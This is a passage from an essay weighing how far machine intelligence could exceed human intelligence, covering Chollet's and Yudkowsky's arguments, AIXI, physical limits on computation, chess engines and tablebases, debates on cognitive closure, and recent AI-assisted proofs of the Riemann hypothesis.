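Towell thinks this is the weakest part of Chollet's argument. Someone can write down 500 variables but can consider only about seven of them at a time, so they may miss a pattern that depends on all 500 together, however good their notes are. Towell's example is AlphaFold, because a protein's shape depends on interactions among all its parts. Chollet could cite AlphaFold as support for his own argument, since people built it as a tool. But biologists had used computers on this problem for decades, and progress came when a machine found the pattern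 for them.

### Does the environment set the limit?

Chollet made a different argument in a 2017 essay, which Yudkowsky's reply quotes at length. He wrote that a gifted person raised in the jungle would never become a scientist, because most human intelligence is stored in books, tools and institutions. He also argued that if the brain were the main limit, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they generally don't. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, he adds that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

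MIRI replies that chimpanzees have an environment too, and it didn't stop people from going far beyond them. Yudkowsky also guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but had to work with ordinary computers, progress might speed up by only 50 times, which would still be a dramatic change.

A standard formula from computing shows how much depends on the time spent waiting. If thinking takes a share *f* of a project and becomes *k* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

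1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If thinking takes half of a project's time, making it 1,000 times faster only doubles the project's speed. Yudkowsky's factor of 50 would require thinking to take about 98% of the time. That seems high for a field that depends on long training runs, although he expects the faster researchers to switch to smaller and quicker experiments. In medicine, where a trial can take years, the time experiments take is likely to slow progress long before any limit on intelligence does.

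Chollet also claimed that science has advanced at a roughly constant rate although the number of scientists has grown enormously. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* similarly estimated from four lists of important advances that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter had not published the analysis, and such lists depend heavily on what their compilers consider important.

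The two main explanations for the decline have different implications for machines. If scientists have already made the easy discoveries, machines will face the same harder problems. If the cause is that scientists can't keep up with one another's work, machines may do better, because copies of a system can share what they learn. Yudkowsky mostly blames human institutions. Another commenter points out that all the usual explanations fit the facts, so we can't tell from the decline which is right.

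### The most intelligent agent that could exist

In his 2017 essay, Chollet also argued from the "no free lunch" theorem that general intelligence doesn't exist. According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. But most of those problems have no pattern, so past experience wouldn't help solve them.

Yudkowsky explains this with a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability that the next toss will be heads as

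(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 1,000 heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives a 1,001/1,002 chance that the next flip is heads. Someone who considered every sequence of heads and tails equally likely would still say one half. Patterns in the real world tend to continue, so Laplace's rule usually does better. A person can also recognise patterns that the rule doesn't account for, such as alternating heads and tails.

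Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended this idea to a definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent that acts, observes the results and receives rewards in every environment that a computer program could simulate. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all environments. V, which is at most 1, is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments get the most weight. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has about one in a million.

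Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, would get a very low score because it could only play chess. A simple program that recorded which actions had earned rewards would score higher.

The formula has a maximum, which an ideal agent called AIXI reaches. AIXI considers every environment that fits its observations, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Even AIXI can fail through bad luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who repeatedly offers you a $10 note. He hands it over each time you say yes, until the 13th offer, when he shoots you for saying yes. Saying yes was still clearly the intelligent choice, given the earlier offers.

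Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. To be sure that a description is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that are still running and might yet produce the right output. That would require solving the halting problem. Even if K were known, working out all the possible futures would take far too much computation.

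A real machine could in principle keep getting closer to AIXI. Legg and Veness acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the definition is hard to turn into a practical test. Legg and Hutter didn't know how people would score, but suggested that we might not do much better than some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling our senses.

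The weighting is also open to dispute. Given the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, but a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and then 58. Legg and Hutter follow Occam's razor and favour the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their use of Occam's razor to justify the measure. The score also depends on which programming language the shortest program is written in. Legg and Hutter expect this to make little difference, but each extra bit in the shortest program halves an environment's weight.

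AIXI therefore shows that we can define a ceiling on intelligence, but not how near to it people are. Other mathematical limits matter more in practice. If a problem has 2ⁿ possible answers and nobody knows a better method than trying them all, a computer a million times faster can increase *n* by only about 20 in the same time. A more intelligent system might find a better method, if one exists, or settle for an approximate answer, which is enough for many useful problems.

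### How much computation does physics allow?

The best-known physical limit comes from Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing a bit of information releases at least a certain amount of heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) calculates that a single nerve impulse uses nearly eight billion times that much energy. By the figures in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), switching one component in a modern computer takes a few thousand times the minimum.

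To compare the brain with these limits, we need to know how much computation it does. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated how many arithmetic operations per second would be enough to match the brain, given the right software. His main method counts the signals passing between neurons, roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second, and allows 1 to 100 operations for each.

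| System | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| One V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 | up to 10¹⁴ |
| Enough to match a human brain | about 10¹⁵ (plausibly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷) |
| Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| An ideal computer using the brain's 20 watts, at Landauer's limit | about 7 × 10²¹ |
| One kilogram of matter, at Lloyd's limit | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |

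The last row comes from the physicist Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another, which gives a maximum of 2E/(πħ) operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd takes E from E = mc², the energy in the computer's entire mass. He doesn't claim that anyone could build this "ultimate laptop", which would have to use all of that energy for computation.

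If Carlsmith's best guess is right, an ideal computer using the same power as a brain could do about seven million times as many operations. This comparison is rough, because one arithmetic operation on an ordinary computer erases several bits, and the brain may work differently. Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, although correcting errors still uses energy.

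Lloyd's limit is too remote to affect any foreseeable machine. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on Landauer's scale as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware. Energy could still limit how many capable systems people can run. *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* estimates that a brain-sized network would use about a kilowatt on current chips, if we knew how to write its software. A billion such networks would use a terawatt, nearly a third of the world's electricity.

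The physicist Lawrence Krauss made a stronger claim in 2015, when he argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, roughly as much power as humanity uses. Sandberg replies that Krauss assumes the brain does much more computation than most estimates suggest. Machines may also do the same task in a completely different way. A person might need an hour to sort a list of a thousand items, while a computer can do it in microseconds.

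Having more computation also doesn't guarantee using it well. When searching through 2ⁿ possibilities, Lloyd's ultimate laptop could handle an *n* only about 119 larger than a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations per second could in the same time.

### How close are chess engines to perfect play?

Chess has a ceiling, and we can measure how far machines have surpassed people at the game. With perfect play by both sides, every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, and no player, however intelligent, can do better than that result against a perfect opponent. Most experts believe the starting position is a draw, but nobody has proved it.

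Magnus Carlsen reached a chess rating of 2882 in 2014, the highest of any person. The best chess programs, known as engines, are rated around 3600. A player with a 700-point lead is expected to score about 98% of the available points. The two scales don't match exactly, because engines earn their ratings mainly by playing one another, but no grandmaster would now expect to win a match against a leading engine.

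Draws become more common in chess as players get stronger. When DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, played 1,000 games against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. Organisers of engine tournaments now often start games from positions that favour one side, because otherwise the best engines would draw nearly every game.

This suggests that the best engines rarely make a mistake serious enough to lose from the normal starting position. If an engine drew 98% of its games against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, the opponent would score 51%, which corresponds to a rating lead of only about 7 points. But an engine can make many small errors without losing, so frequent draws don't show that it nearly always finds the best move.

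We can check this only for simple positions. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Chess has roughly 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. At one operation per position, the ideal 20-watt computer would take about two million billion years to go through them.

Chess ratings also show how widely human skill varies. A casual player might be rated 1000, about 1,900 points below Carlsen at his peak, and that gap is much wider than the one between Carlsen and the engines. Programs took about 30 years to cross the human range, from competing with amateurs in tournaments in 1967 to first beating a world champion in a match in 1997. This counts against Yudkowsky's picture of people crowded into a tiny dot, at least for skill at chess. However, rating points are harder to gain near perfect play, so equal gaps don't necessarily represent equal differences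 in understanding.

### Do advantages in games carry over?

AlphaGo Zero took three days to surpass the knowledge of Go that people had built up over many centuries. Yudkowsky thinks this lesson probably extends to much more general abilities, and he sees no strong reason why a more general system couldn't do the same in scientific investigation. Learning rules range from Laplace's formula to the human mind, each suited to a wider class of problems than the last, and he sees no sharp break between them.

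The argument refutes the claim that no machine can go far beyond the best people at anything. It is weaker as a prediction about science, because AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million practice games, and a biologist running one experiment a week would take about 94,000 years to run that many. A general system would have to learn from far fewer attempts or find a simulation accurate enough to replace most of the experiments.

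Flexibility is another problem. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess had changed, Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, but Deep Blue would have been useless without help from its programmers. AlphaZero was more flexible, since the same method learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but its designers had to supply the rules of each.

In mathematics, where a program can check the work, AI has solved some problems that people had failed to solve, although Astra failed on most of the Erdős conjectures it tried.

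Biology offers an early test of Yudkowsky's prediction. In 2017, he suggested that a superhuman AI might solve the protein folding problem and then use the solution to create biological systems at will. AlphaFold solved much of the protein folding problem within about three years, without general intelligence. But biologists still can't design living systems at will, because they also need to know how proteins behave together in a cell and have to test their designs in the laboratory.

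## Could people follow what such a system understands?

A machine that went far beyond people might tell us what it had found and still leave us unable to follow it. But we could follow some discoveries that were new to us. At the start of November 2026, for example, nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians understood the question and knew what would count as an answer. Philosophers disagree about whether there is also knowledge that people could never grasp, however long they tried and however good their teacher.

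### Concepts that a mind can't form

In his 1989 article *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?*, the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that there is a limit to what people can understand. He called a kind of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it can't form the concepts the theory needs. A dog is cognitively closed to the theory of electrons, and more time or better teaching would not help it.

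McGinn's main example of something people can't understand was how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection acquaints us only with our experiences, and examining the brain acquaints us only with cells and their activity. McGinn thought that some natural property of the brain links the two, and that neither method could give us a concept of it. Since closure depends on the kind of mind, a different kind of mind might grasp that concept easily.

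The weak point in McGinn's argument is his claim that no inference could bridge the gap between the brain and consciousness. Physicists formed the concept of a magnetic field without ever seeing one, by guessing at what would explain the things they did see. He answered that we build such concepts by analogy with things we observe, so a theory of the brain reached this way would only add more physical properties. It is hard to accept that we always form concepts by such analogies, because quantum theory resembles nothing anyone has observed directly.

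### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if Rees means speed and memory, computers can supply what we lack, as pencil and paper have done for centuries (quoted in the online discussion *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai*). If Rees means some deeper inability, Deutsch considers the idea no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that, apart from speed and memory, there is no limit on the programs a person can run.

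That last step seems too quick. Chimpanzees can't follow quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees can't create explanations at all, whereas a mind that can create some can create any. A participant in *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* denies that human minds are universal in this way. A truly universal computer has unlimited memory and will run any program, but our memory is finite and we can't wipe our brains and start again, so we may be stuck with some built-in ways of thinking.

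A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it. With enough paper and time, she could work through every multiplication in AlphaZero's network, arrive at its move, and still have no idea why the move was good. Deutsch therefore needs a further argument that people can turn any computation they can carry out into an explanation they can understand.

Even if he is right, his argument still allows for explanations too long for anyone to finish reading. Someone who read one line of a proof every ten seconds, for eight hours a day, would need about 16 years to read 17 million lines and about 950 years to read a billion.

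Some proofs have to be enormously long. Suppose that, for some set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, a program could use the length of any provable statement to calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this. So for any limit that a program can calculate this way, some provable statement has no proof that short. Adding new axioms can drastically shorten some of these proofs. This gives Deutsch a partial answer, because he thinks people can find better ideas.

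### Could anyone show that people are closed to something?

People's failure to understand something so far is poor evidence that they can't understand it. They have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but they haven't concluded that the human mind can't understand prime numbers. It is also hard to see how we could identify a particular concept that we can't form, since identifying it would seem to require having it.

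We can be confident that dogs can't understand electrons because we understand electrons ourselves. A more capable machine could be in the same position with us. It might predict experiments that no human theory could predict, then fail for decades to teach anyone how, despite being an excellent teacher of everything else. That would be good evidence for McGinn's general view, but not proof, because someone might still find a better way to explain the theory. Deutsch's view is no easier to confirm, since explaining one thing successfully doesn't show that the next attempt will succeed. In practice, we can only look at cases where machines already have answers that people lack.

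### Perfect play without reasons

Chess endgame tablebases offer an unusually clear case. A tablebase lists every position with a small number of pieces and the result of perfect play from each. To build one, a program starts from every checkmate position and works backwards. It finds the positions from which a player can deliver checkmate, then the positions in which every move by the opponent allows this, and so on. Positions it never reaches are draws.

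The complete tablebase for seven pieces, finished in 2018, covers about 424 trillion positions. A person looking at one every second would need about 13 million years to see them all. In one of these positions, White can force checkmate in 549 moves against the best defence. (In an ordinary game it would be a draw, because a player can claim one after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.) The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands the moves in similar wins, some more than 200 moves long, no better than a beginner does.

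People understand a good deal here. The method takes a paragraph to explain, and anyone can look up a particular reply to check that it loses. But nobody has a reason for White's first move that is much shorter than the list of everything that could follow it. The tablebase doesn't contain such a reason either. It stores results, so this isn't a case of a machine that understands something it can't explain. There may be no short reason, or there may be one that nobody has thought of.

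In simpler endings, players have learned from these databases. Two analysts claimed in 1851 that a lone knight could draw against two bishops by reaching a particular defensive set-up. Tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 78 moves. The grandmaster John Nunn has written three books on endings based on what he found in tablebases, but he had to work out the useful rules himself.

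### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero constantly encounters positions it has never seen, so its network must contain something more general than a list of positions to look up. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract some of this knowledge and teach it to people.

They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a list of numbers *v*. For each concept, they looked for the list that minimises

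‖v‖₁ = |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

subject to conditions that tie *v* to a sequence of moves, such as a plan to regroup the pieces. Minimising this sum pushes most of the numbers to zero, which strips out whatever the concept doesn't need. The method draws on AlphaZero's search as well as its network. It would miss any concept that the network doesn't represent as a single direction.

Schut and colleagues then discarded most of what they found. They kept a concept only if another AI system that lacked it could learn it and use it to choose better moves. They also compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games, and kept only concepts that contained something absent from the human games. The human games covered a wider variety of positions, so a narrow sample of human play doesn't explain the difference.

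Finally, they turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles for four of the world's leading grandmasters. In one position, most strong players would capture a pawn with the rook and keep attacking on the king's side. AlphaZero instead retreated its queen to the back row so it could move its pieces to the other side of the board. By AlphaZero's evaluation, only this plan kept White's advantage.

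All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its choices, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. The ideas mostly combined familiar principles in unfamiliar ways. Schut and colleagues suspect that people learn early which principles suit which positions, and that AlphaZero never acquired those habits.

The experiment included only four players, and their better scores could partly reflect a feel for the moves AlphaZero tends to choose. The researchers had also selected concepts that another system could learn, so the experiment can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned. Some of its strength comes from calculating more than a person can, which can't be taught. Still, centuries of human play had not produced these ideas, and experts learned some of them from examples alone, so at least for those ideas, the obstacle was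 that nobody had shown them to people.

### Proofs that people can trust but not follow

In mathematics, people can know for certain that something is true without knowing why. In 1976, computers checked a huge number of cases to help prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Terence Tao says there is still no conceptually clear proof, according to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, a Japanese report on interviews with mathematicians. Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the best way to stack spheres also relied on long calculations. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that the referees could not certify the whole proof after years of work, so Hales set out to have a computer check it.

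Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme example so far. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

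Litt had already distinguished two reasons why people might not understand such a proof. The explanation might be bad, or the argument might be too complicated to read in a lifetime. In the second case, he told the interviewers, mathematicians would be more certain of something they already believed, but their lives would hardly change. If they had some hope of understanding the proof, many of them would try to, with AI's help.

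So far the Riemann proof looks more like a bad explanation. At ten seconds a line, the 76,000-line version that Claude later helped to produce would take about 26 eight-hour days to read. Understanding it would take longer, since each line may depend on years of study, but the length of the original evidently did not reflect how complicated the argument had to be. Alpöge expected others to simplify it massively.

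A related proof has already been condensed much further. One of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October proved a weaker version of the hypothesis in 49 pages. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise the argument in half a page (Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*). Jonathan Keating at Oxford said that this earlier proof used many things people had "toyed with" but never put together (Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*). Schut and colleagues found something similar in chess.

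Part of the difficulty is that people normally learn from more than the proof itself. A mathematician who has spent years on a problem knows which approaches failed and which steps matter, and some of this gets into the paper. Tao calls this knowledge the "penumbra". A proof that arrives as code has very little of it. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks researchers can still make progress by dividing such a proof into parts and studying them separately. The physicist Adam Brown, of Google DeepMind, expects AI to become better than people at both finding and explaining proofs.

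Some people deny that an unintelligible argument is a proof. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) argues that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Jordan Ellenberg at the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that 20 billion tokens of unreadable Lean wouldn't be a proof for him. According to *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* in The New Indian Express, Tao compared the recent successes to strip-mining, which takes everything valuable and leaves the land barren.

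Whether a proof that nobody can follow should be called a proof is partly a choice of words, but the objection to it is serious. Hundreds of papers or more assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true. If an AI system proved it in a way nobody could follow, mathematicians could rely on the hypothesis without knowing why it holds. But the proof would teach them little, and they couldn't adapt its method to a new problem until someone understood it.

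Lean also protects mathematicians from arguments that only sound right. Tao told Live Science that bad mathematicians used to be recognizable by their bad writing, and that AI has "broken that signal" (*'Proof by intimidation'*). In medicine, people who can't follow a machine's reasoning would have to test its advice on patients. They have accepted treatments on that basis before. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Trials can show that a drug works in the patients who took it, but without an explanation it is much harder to predict who else it will help or harm.
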